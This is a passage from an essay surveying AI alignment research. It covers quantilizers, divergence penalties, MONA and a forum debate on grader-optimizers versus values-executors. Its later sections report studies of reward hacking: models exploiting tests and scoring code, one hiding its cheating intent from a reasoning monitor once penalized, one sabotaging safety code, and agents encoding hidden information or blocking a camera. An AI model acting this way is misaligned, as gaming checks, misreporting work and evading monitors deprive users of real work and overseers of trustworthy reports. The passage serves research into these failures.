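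A distribution learned from people is more promising. But one reader asked what happens if the model of people is accurate enough to predict with near certainty that a person would do X. If X has a probability of 99.9%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will do X at least 90% of the time, so it gains little over imitation. The remaining 0.1% of probability may also reflect quirks of the model more than anything a person would do. The reply was that people often fail to choose a plan only because they didn't think of it, so a designer might vary what the simulated person thinks of first.

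Very small values of q are also hard to implement. A program can quantilize with q = 0.01 by drawing a few thousand plans and ranking them. When q is one in 10^20, it needs a cleverer search, and there is no known general method for making such a search stay within the limit. *Quantilization*, a page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

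Long sequences of decisions weaken the guarantee further. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately can make a step up to 1/q times as likely, and so a sequence of T steps up to (1/q)^T times as likely. With q = 0.01, that factor reaches a million after three steps, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster.

Taylor illustrates this with a program that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution is a fair coin, so doubling the probability of either choice makes it certain. If another computer records the trades as zeros and ones and runs them as a program, a million harmless-looking trades could be the code for a dangerous AI. Independent random choices would almost never produce that code, but limiting each trade separately doesn't rule it out.

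If harms at different steps add up, the 1/q limit still holds for the total. In other cases, the designer can apply the quantilizer once to the whole plan, including its responses to future events. This restores the limit but requires a base distribution over whole plans, which is much harder to obtain than one over single trades.

### Penalties for leaving familiar behavior

Chatbot developers commonly use a softer restriction. They train a model to earn a high reward but subtract a penalty for departing from a base policy, usually a model that imitates human text. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that led to the softmax formula earlier.

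Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make a good case for such penalties. Designers choose a measure because it tracks what they want under ordinary conditions. With typical drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a program that controls some of the cars can raise the average speed without shortening commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, the measured gain minus the penalty gives a lower limit on the true improvement. The penalty can be smaller when the original correlation is stronger.

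The usual penalty has a weakness, however, because it is an average. Suppose an adversarial plan has a base probability of one in a billion. Raising that to 1 in 100, while keeping the other plans in proportion to each other, adds only about 0.15 to the divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can have a divergence of up to 4.6, but it could never make the plan more likely than 1 in 10 million. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward with only a small divergence while doing no better than the base policy.

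Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of how much more likely something has become. In the same example it is about 100,000, compared with 99 for the quantilizer. They also apply it to the situations a policy reaches instead of its individual actions. A slight turn of the steering wheel is a small change in a driver's actions, but it may put the car in a ditch for the rest of the trip. In tests on traffic control, a simulated pandemic, blood sugar management and language models, penalizing unfamiliar situations led to better results on the true objective than ordinary training did. Penalizing unfamiliar actions was hard to tune in some of these tests.

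### Imitators that can't rule things out

A base policy that has only learned to imitate trustworthy people may allow actions they would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2024) explains why. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but the imitator has too little evidence to be sure and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. That is a nearly perfect description of the person. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty for diverging from it, and sometimes presses the button. An agent that always presses the button incurs a one-time penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms).

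Cohen and colleagues prove a much stronger result for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behavior and favors simple ones. One explanation is "the person acts as usual". Another is "the person acts as usual until some new event happens, and then does whatever maximizes the reward". Both fit the evidence equally well until the event happens. If describing the event and the reward takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must give the second explanation a weight of at least about one in a million. An agent can then wait for the event and maximize the reward afterward, with a total penalty of at most about 14 nats over its whole life.

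More training data barely helps. It makes some events familiar, but simple events that have never happened before keep turning up, just as self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions.

No one can build the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. In each conversation, it could diverge from the model's predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, so a long series of silences earned a steady reward. The agent used much of the 20 nats early in the conversation to establish the silence. After that, the model predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence.

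With 10 nats the teacher was silent less reliably. A divergence of 10 nats from real conversations would still imply that in roughly one in 22,000 of them, a teacher repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you", which Cohen and colleagues doubt. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. The silence was unpleasant rather than dangerous, and it wasn't a strategy for taking control. But it supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behavior that its imitator fails to rule out.

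One alternative is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps several plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model assigns 70%, 30% and 0% to three actions, while another assigns 60%, 39% and 1%. The imitator uses 60%, 30% and 0%, and asks a person what to do the remaining 10% of the time. If one of its models is correct, it never takes an action that the person would never take, and it asks for help less often over time. However, nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, and an agent that stays close to it may miss good plans that no person would think of.

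### Improving the penalty or the evaluator

Later work has mostly tried to make these penalties more targeted. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a penalty needs a reasonably good base policy or evaluator. If the base policy is poor, staying close to it limits performance, and loosening the penalty brings back the problems caused by the evaluator's errors.

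One answer is to change the evaluator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. A language model trained on it did better without a divergence penalty than with one. This approach relies on the evaluator to detect what it can't evaluate, much as Wei Dai's error code did. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead describes training a policy against a reward function chosen to make the policy perform badly, and reports better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

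The harm from optimization also seems to depend on the route training takes, not only on the policy's total distance from the original. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested a method that periodically replaces the base policy with the current one. In theory, training in k stages this way should lead to the same policy as training in one stage with a penalty k times weaker. The two approaches got similar scores from the reward model, but true quality was significantly higher with staged training.

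A survey of such methods, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), recommends combining limits on drift with changes to the reward. Optimizing less doesn't make an unreliable evaluator reliable, and a better-shaped reward can still fail under strong enough optimization.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Shortening a planner's horizon is another way to remove dangerous plans, but by itself it also removes useful ones. Farquhar and colleagues try to avoid this loss with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). The senior author, Rohin Shah, had doubted that a short list of plans makes a planner safe.

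In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action becomes more likely if it leads to high rewards later, even when nobody understands why. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. The overseer judges whether the action seems useful for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still take part in long projects, but it gets no credit for setting up a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

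Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second step easy. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In another task, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, the model scored about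 as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to its performance.

In the third task, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so the agent could earn extra reward by blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analyzed the released data from a neural network version of this task. In that data, agents with ordinary training used this trick 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA never used it and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

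These results depend on how the overseer gives approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the actual outcome after a second, unchanging model read the loan summary, the agent learned to pass the nationality to that model and the cheating returned. In the grid task, they computed perfect approval from a policy that already behaved correctly, which a designer with a new problem wouldn't have. Heath instead used approval that a program had learned from examples. His best run showed no cheating but completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that mostly fails has little chance to cheat, and Heath's training runs were very short, so his result is better evidence about how hard it is to build a good overseer than about whether MONA is safe.

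MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from fooling the overseer with a single action. For instance, a programming assistant could write code that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. They don't know how small the steps would have to be for a very capable system.

MONA also discards good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and recognized only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer with their judgment would probably have disapproved of it, and MONA would have trained the program to play something else. Because of this drawback, and because the risks were still limited, Farquhar and colleagues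 didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

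## Do planners seek out errors or stumble on them?

If an agent meets adversarial plans only by accident, a modest precaution may be enough, but if it seeks them out, the precaution has to withstand everything the agent can think of. Turner believes that whether an agent seeks them out depends on what it is aiming at. Shah thinks the aim matters much less, and the two argued about it at length, with Charles Foster mostly on Turner's side.

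### Two versions of Bill

Turner calls an agent a grader-optimizer if its main or only aim is to get a high output from an evaluator. A values-executor aims at something in the world, such as diamonds, and uses evaluations only as a means to that end. Evaluation-child, who ended up scribbling on a blackboard, is a grader-optimizer, and value-child is a values-executor.

Two scenes about a man named Bill show the difference. In one, Bill finds his workshop windows broken and his diamonds gone. He thinks of calling the police, but takes a few more seconds to look for other ideas because he has lost diamonds before by acting on his first idea. He decides not to speculate about where the diamonds went because he expects that would delay finding them. In the other scene, Bill lies on his bed, wanting only to believe that he has real diamonds. As a boy, he could fool himself for a moment by imagining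 that he went to school and also had tons of diamonds. Now he is studying psychology and neuroscience to learn how to delude himself better.

Both Bills evaluate plans, but the Bill in the workshop is a values-executor and the Bill on the bed is a grader-optimizer. Turner says that someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer. That person would be one if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

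A commenter asked whether this distinction still makes sense for a person who searches through a great many plans. Turner thought it did, because such a person would not strongly want to be handed the highest-rated plan in existence, whereas a grader-optimizer would want that more than anything else. The person might be curious about the plan, but they wouldn't want it in order to carry it out.

Turner also thinks mistakes in the two kinds of aim have very different results. If one fanatic who loves pink diamonds and another who loves white ones both became superintelligent, Turner would expect both to make diamonds. He would not expect diamonds from a superintelligence that aimed at high evaluations of its diamond-making. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, he argues that an agent's values guide its optimization and are not the target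 of it, so they don't have to withstand an attack.

### One difficulty or two?

Foster gave the clearest argument for preferring values-executors. He began with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the agent may learn to go to the coin or to go right, and nobody can tell which until someone moves the coin. Foster therefore thinks the main problem in making AI safe is getting an agent whose decisions depend on the right thing.

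Designers who want a grader-optimizer have to solve this problem, since the agent's decisions must depend on the grade the evaluator would give. They also have to build an evaluator that the agent can't exploit. Designers who want a values-executor only have to make its decisions depend on diamonds. It could still make mistakes, such as buying cubic zirconia from a swindler, but it would use its intelligence to avoid being fooled, while a grader-optimizer would use its intelligence to get higher grades. Foster saw no reason why the concept of a diamond should be harder to teach than that of the grader. Even if it were, he thought the difference would be tiny compared with the difficulty of building an evaluator that nothing can exploit.

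Another commenter wrote the argument as a sum. If instilling a goal has difficulty d₁ and making an evaluator robust has difficulty d₂, then building a values-executor has difficulty d₁ and building a grader-optimizer has difficulty d₁ + d₂, which is greater as long as d₂ is positive. Shah answered that d₂ is close to zero for anyone who has already dealt with d₁, because both difficulties come from people's trouble judging an AI's plans accurately.

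Shah's argument starts from training. Suppose an agent puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and its trainers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. They are then teaching it to value pictures. To instill the right values, the trainers have to judge the agent's plans correctly. But if they can do that, they already have a robust evaluator, and a grader-optimizer that used it would be safe too. Shah himself called this argument loose. He noted that judging plans fairly well might be enough to instill good values, while a grader-optimizer might need an evaluator that is almost never wrong.

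The size of that gap depends on the kind of mistakes the trainers make. Suppose they reward 10,000 attempts to make diamonds, and 100 of the rewards are mistakes. If the mistakes have nothing in common, "make diamonds" is still the simplest lesson that fits nearly all the rewards, and the agent will probably learn it. A grader-optimizer with the same trainers could do much worse, because it needs only one of those mistakes to bring a high enough grade. But if all 100 mistakes involve pictures, "make things that look like diamonds on camera" fits all 10,000 rewards, while "make diamonds" fits only 9,900. Foster's argument therefore works well for scattered errors, and Shah's for errors that follow a pattern.

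### Slightly wrong values

Turner objected that an agent's values don't have to be perfect, because an agent that values diamonds through many small rules would still make diamonds if it lost one of those rules.

Shah was worried about wrong rules, not missing ones. Trainers might reward an agent for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks because those thoughts led it to diamonds at the time. Much later, the agent might fill the universe with clear quartz. If values do the optimizing, as Turner says, an agent with a wrong value will pursue the wrong thing with all its ability. Another critic of Turner's approach listed other goals that training might instill by mistake, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds.

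Values-executors also seem to have a large advantage because people don't have to keep judging correctly for as long. A grader-optimizer needs an accurate evaluator for as long as it runs, even after it has become far more intelligent than it was at the start, whereas a values-executor in principle needs accurate rewards only during training.

Shah thought the difference between a values-executor and an evaluator was smaller than it looks, because a values-executor that becomes more intelligent isn't obviously safe either. If people could edit their own brains, he expected that several would be careless enough to destroy themselves. A values-executor would need to think about its values in light of what it had learned, and to avoid changes that might corrupt them. An evaluator could require the same caution. It could refuse any plan that made the AI much more intelligent without improving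 the evaluator too. Besides the finished plan, it could examine the reasoning that produced it and even the AI's whole training history. Shah saw no reason why this caution would be easier to build into a values-executor than into an evaluator.

### How pure must a diamond be?

Foster claimed that a grader-optimizer works against itself, so even an agent with bad goals would give up this way of thinking once it reflected. Shah replied that some agents can't ask whether their evaluator is mistaken. AIXI, for instance, maximizes a reward signal that comes from outside it, and would gain nothing by its own standard if it stopped. Foster conceded that he had claimed too much.

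Shah argued that if an agent can question its evaluator, a values-executor can also question its values, and it then has the same problem. He imagined an AI that values diamonds and runs fleets of diamond factories. It thinks of a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. At that scale, even a 0.001% efficiency gain is worth a lot. But the AI isn't sure how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, so it examines its concept of a diamond. Shah said this AI could be described as searching for errors in its own concept while also trying to defend the concept against that search. He asked how this differs from what a grader-optimizer does.

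Foster answered that all of this AI's thinking, including its thinking about how to think, serves the goal of making diamonds. It can make mistakes, but no part of it is trying to fool the rest. It might look for other ways to save energy that don't raise the question. Or it might accept 99.9% purity, but only if it first finds a way to commit itself never to lower the threshold again. Otherwise, it could keep accepting another 0.1% of impurity because the new stones were almost the same as the old ones, and after 100 rounds a tenth of every stone would be something else. Foster guessed, with low confidence, that the AI would eventually tolerate roughly the level of impurity it had thought normal when it first formed its idea of a diamond.

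That is a good answer to the worry that the concept will drift, but it only keeps the AI faithful to the original concept. If that concept was already wrong, the AI will protect it as carefully as it would a correct one.

Shah made a similar point about the Bill who wants to believe he has diamonds. This Bill might hesitate to put electrodes in his brain, in case the person who enjoyed the result was no longer him, and he might study consciousness first. He is careful about errors too, as he understands them. His goal is odd but consistent, and only someone who wanted him to make diamonds would say he had gone wrong.

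### A challenge to tell the difference

Shah therefore thought it misleading to examine the AI alone. He said both designs contain a conflict once the designers are included. The designers try to make the AI's goal match what they want, while the AI pursues whatever its goal ranks highly, including things the designers would hate.

Foster objected that a values-executor has no particular interest in the difference between its values and its designers' values. It has no reason to prefer a plan just because people would dislike it. It even has a reason to stop its values from drifting further from its designers', since it wants to keep pursuing the values it has now. Shah replaced the AI's values with an evaluator's ratings in Foster's paragraph and asked which sentence had become false.

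In the same comment, Foster had argued that a grader-optimizer wants to manipulate its evaluator even when everything has gone according to plan. Shah answered that in that case the evaluator would be impossible to manipulate. Foster was assuming that the designers had given the agent the motive they intended, with whatever evaluator they had, while Shah was assuming that they had also built a good evaluator.

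Shah then challenged others to describe a way for a grader-optimizer to fail that has no equivalent for a values-executor. The story had to end in actual harm and avoid words like "trying" and "caring". A grader-optimizer that altered its own mind to feel that it had lots of diamonds would not meet the challenge, because a values-executor whose trainers rewarded it whenever it saw diamonds might come to value the sight of them and alter its own vision. The exchange with Foster produced no story that met the challenge. This is some evidence for Shah's view, though every failure could have an equivalent that is much less likely. The challenge asked for stories of similar likelihood, but nobody had a way to measure that.

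### Where they converged

Foster and Shah disagreed less about what would solve the problem for both designs. Foster suggested that people need to understand the reasons behind a model's decisions. During training, they could see which thoughts they were reinforcing, which would let them give the agent the right values even if its plans were too complicated for them to judge. During use, they could check whether a grader-optimizer predicted a high grade for its plan only because the plan would trick the grader. Shah was happy to count this as judging plans accurately, since a person who has seen how the AI arrived at a plan can have good reason to trust it without being able to predict everything the plan will do.

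They agreed that neither design was obviously better. Foster still preferred values-executors, because a grader-optimizer would be safe only while people kept checking its reasons, and helping those checks succeed would not be one of its goals. He also asked why people with tools good enough for this checking wouldn't use them to give the agent the right goal from the start.

Shah answered that people don't yet know which goal they want an AI to have. They might prefer an AI that does some scientific research and nothing else, or one that helps them work out what they value. An evaluator can favor a plan for finding out whether diamonds or sapphires are better, whereas the trainers of a values-executor have to decide which of the two to reward. Shah expected some other design to suit such tasks best, but if he had to choose between a values-executor and a grader-optimizer, he would take the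 grader-optimizer.

Turner and Shah did not get as far, partly because they couldn't agree on what a grader-optimizer is. Turner sketched a diamond-making program that keeps any change to its plan that raises the rating from its "diamond shard". Shah asked why this wasn't a grader-optimizer. Turner said that a grader-optimizer would choose plans by predicting the shard's output, while his program predicts diamonds. Shah pointed out that both programs follow a number from a predictive model.

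Turner's best reply was that training shapes which plans an agent's plan generator proposes. A businessman and an animal-welfare activist rank plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because they have spent years learning about different things. An agent rewarded in training for high ratings will have learned tricks for getting them and will readily think of studying the rating program, whereas an agent rewarded for diamonds seldom will. Shah accepted this but thought it helped his side. If the difference comes from the history of rewards, the argument has to be about how training will go, which he had been asking about from the beginning.

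Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction and that none of his attempts at a definition had been good enough. He also offered a guess at how hard each of them considered the two stages of the work:

| | Turner | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the intended motive into a grader-optimizer | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Getting the intended motive into a values-executor | Moderate to hard | Hard |
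| Getting good results from that grader-optimizer | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Getting good results from that values-executor | Hard | Hard |

Shah neither confirmed nor corrected these ratings. He said he still had no definition that separated Turner's program from the proposals Turner criticized, so he couldn't tell which step of Turner's argument he disagreed with.

### Doing what feels right and chasing the feeling

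Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought that part of the dispute came from conflating two claims. The first is that people do what they feel motivated to do. This is close to a tautology. If the "grader" in a person's head is the feeling that something is a good idea, then everybody acts on their grader's output. The second claim is that people think about how to get that feeling and do whatever will produce it, which is true of hedonists but not of people in general.

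A woman who decides to visit her sick father does so because the idea feels right. She isn't looking for the idea that would feel most right, and she would refuse a pill that made staying at home feel even better. In Byrnes's terms, every agent's goal is somewhere in its internal picture of the world. The goal can be in the part that represents diamonds, or in the small part that represents the agent's own evaluator giving a high score. Both kinds of agent act on their evaluator's output. Turner replied that he had kept expecting to find a disagreement with Byrnes but had not really found one.

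Byrnes's distinction explains why Turner's program can follow its ratings without aiming at them, but it doesn't show that the program is safe, as Byrnes noted in a comment on a different essay. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an AI whose concept of a diamond is slightly different. The AI finds a plan that it rates as an excellent and original way to make lots of diamonds, but that the programmer considers a loophole. This conflict exists even if the description leaves out the programmer. Byrnes also suspected that Turner's real objection was to simple evaluators that never change. An evaluator could instead compare a plan with a billion remembered patterns and average the results. It would then work about as well after losing a few patterns, much like the small rules in Turner's account of values.

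### Diamonds and Liemonds

In the forum discussion about whether safety measures need to withstand an adversary, a critic of Turner's argument made the dispute more concrete by imagining "Liemonds", fakes that cost much less to make than diamonds. The AI's value function, the part that scores possible situations, can't distinguish them from real diamonds. The critic gave the AI three options for what to think about next. It could simulate other superintelligences (some of them possibly hostile), study how to make diamonds, or study how to make Liemonds.

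A reflective AI would reject the simulations, for the reason Turner gives. But it would notice that it could make far more Liemonds than diamonds, so it would study Liemonds. By its own standard, this wouldn't be a mistake. The critic asked how the AI was supposed to know that Liemonds didn't count.

A defender of Turner's view replied that the AI would have no reason to think about Liemonds at all. In the defender's picture, the AI uses its planning module to find ways to get diamonds, not ways to get the highest possible number out of its value function. It might read about geology or go to jewelry stores, and that would lead it to diamonds. Nobody makes Liemonds by accident while trying to make diamonds, because the process is different. The AI would accept a Liemond if someone offered it one, but it wouldn't go looking for one.

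The critic thought this underestimated what an intelligent agent would come up with. Someone who cares deeply about saving lives, and has only ever saved people of flesh and blood, may still think of freezing people's heads so that their minds can later be uploaded into a pleasant computer simulation. By the standard of evolution this would be a bizarre loophole, since uploaded people have no genes to pass on, but the person thinks of it because it follows from their values and their knowledge of the world. Similarly, an AI that can plan to open a printing shop can also plan to print counterfeit money. The defender agreed that a smart AI could think of such a plan but doubted that it would particularly want to carry it out.

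They also disagreed about what training would reinforce. The critic supposed that an agent finds an error in its value function about every 100 training steps, and that people's corrections take about 50 steps to fix it. While the error lasts, training rewards the agent for exploiting it. The correction removes the reward for that trick but doesn't punish the habit of trying tricks, and some 50 steps later the agent finds another. Over 10,000 steps, training would reward the habit about 100 times and never punish it. The defender answered that training would constantly reward the agent for making diamonds, so the habit of trying tricks would keep losing influence.

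Both effects could occur, and which is stronger would depend on the details. A rarely rewarded habit may fade if ordinary work is well rewarded, or survive as a fallback for when ordinary work fails. The critic considered punishing the part of the agent that proposes actions whenever the value function turned out to be wrong, but expected this to make the agent explore too little during training.

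The defender and the critic did agree that if an agent chooses by scoring all possible futures, or by a shortcut that gives the same result, its value function has to withstand the search. The defender didn't expect anyone to build a capable agent that way, but the critic thought this kind of planning might work very well.

A commenter on another of Turner's essays distinguished two kinds of error. Some turn up only in situations that would never occur without a bizarre search, such as a sequence of flashing lights and clicks that makes people enjoy kicking puppies. Others turn up in situations that are new but easy to foresee, much as someone who has never seen a knitting video can guess that they exist. Turner's argument is most convincing for errors like the flashing lights, because an agent that wants diamonds has no reason to seek them out. But counterfeit money is easy to foresee, and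 an agent that understands the world well will think of it without looking for flaws.

### Agents that cheat on tests

Language models that write and run code offer some evidence on this question, because they sometimes pass a test without doing the task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at one set of research tasks, but in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a larger and more varied set. METR thinks the rates differ partly because the model could see all of the scoring code in the research tasks. In one of those tasks, which asked for a faster program, o3 cheated in all 21 attempts. Some of its exploits interfered with how the task measured speed and left the program as slow as before.

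The model seems to have understood what people wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether such behavior was what the user intended, it answered no every time. Telling it to solve the task in the intended way made little difference, and it still cheated in most attempts.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench* to measure cheating more directly. They changed the tests for standard programming problems to contradict the written description of the task. No solution that follows the description can pass, so a model that passes must have exploited the tests. In one version, based on problems from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more often.

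On short, self-contained problems, a strict instruction to stop if the tests were wrong reduced GPT-5's cheating from around 90% to about 1%. The same kind of instruction helped much less on the larger software projects. Giving the model a way to report that a task was impossible worked better there, reducing its cheating from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero.

GPT-5 usually took that offer, which an agent that cared only about passing the tests would have ignored. This suggests that passing was not GPT-5's only aim. It may instead have had a strong habit of producing something that passes, which it dropped when it had another acceptable way to finish. A model could also behave like this if its training had rewarded it for reporting impossible tasks.

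### Did training teach them to cheat?

Two laboratory papers from 2025 show how training can produce this behavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described an OpenAI model that learned to cheat while training on programming tasks. It often stated its intention to cheat in the reasoning before its answer. When they penalized it for such reasoning, it learned to leave the intention out and went on cheating. The solution on which Foster and Shah converged, reading a model's reasons, therefore helps people only if training hasn't taught the model to hide them.

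In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in other situations. In one test, it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. When they repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost constantly, but its bad behavior elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

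So the same rewards for the same behavior can produce quite different agents, depending on how the model interprets the behavior. That supports Turner and Foster's claim that the motives training instills matter, and that we can't infer them from the scores an agent earned. It also supports Shah's claim that mistakes in judging an AI's work can instill bad values. The people who wrote those programming tests wanted working programs, but made the mistake of rewarding anything that passed.

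### What the cheating can decide

These agents are bounded planners. They consider very few of the programs they could write, yet they find exploits that a random search would almost never reach. So considering only a few plans does not protect against exploits if training has shaped the process that generates those plans, as Shah said about plan generators. MONA's experiments with ordinary training also support this.

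Some of the exploits are also clearly deliberate, as when a model changes how a task measures speed and says, when asked, that the user wouldn't have wanted this. The wrong programs that passed in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, however, seem to have been accidents.

Still, these models exploited somebody else's evaluator, and a model can get past a test without being fooled about anything. Turner would say that such a model resembles evaluation-child, which he never claimed was safe. He claims that an agent that really wants working programs would not search for ways to trick itself into believing that a broken one works. None of these measurements tests that claim, since nobody has established what the models wanted. But the results do make it harder to assume that ordinary training will produce value-child, because these models' trainers would presumably have preferred it.

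A more direct test of the dispute would train an agent to pursue something it can recognize but can't perfectly distinguish from an imitation that is easier to make, as in the Liemond example. The imitation would be absent during training and available afterward only if the agent worked out how to make it. If an agent able to discover the imitation kept making the real thing, that would support Turner's defender. If it switched as soon as it understood that the imitation took less effort, the critic would have been right about that agent, and the experimenters could then vary the training to see what affects the outcome.
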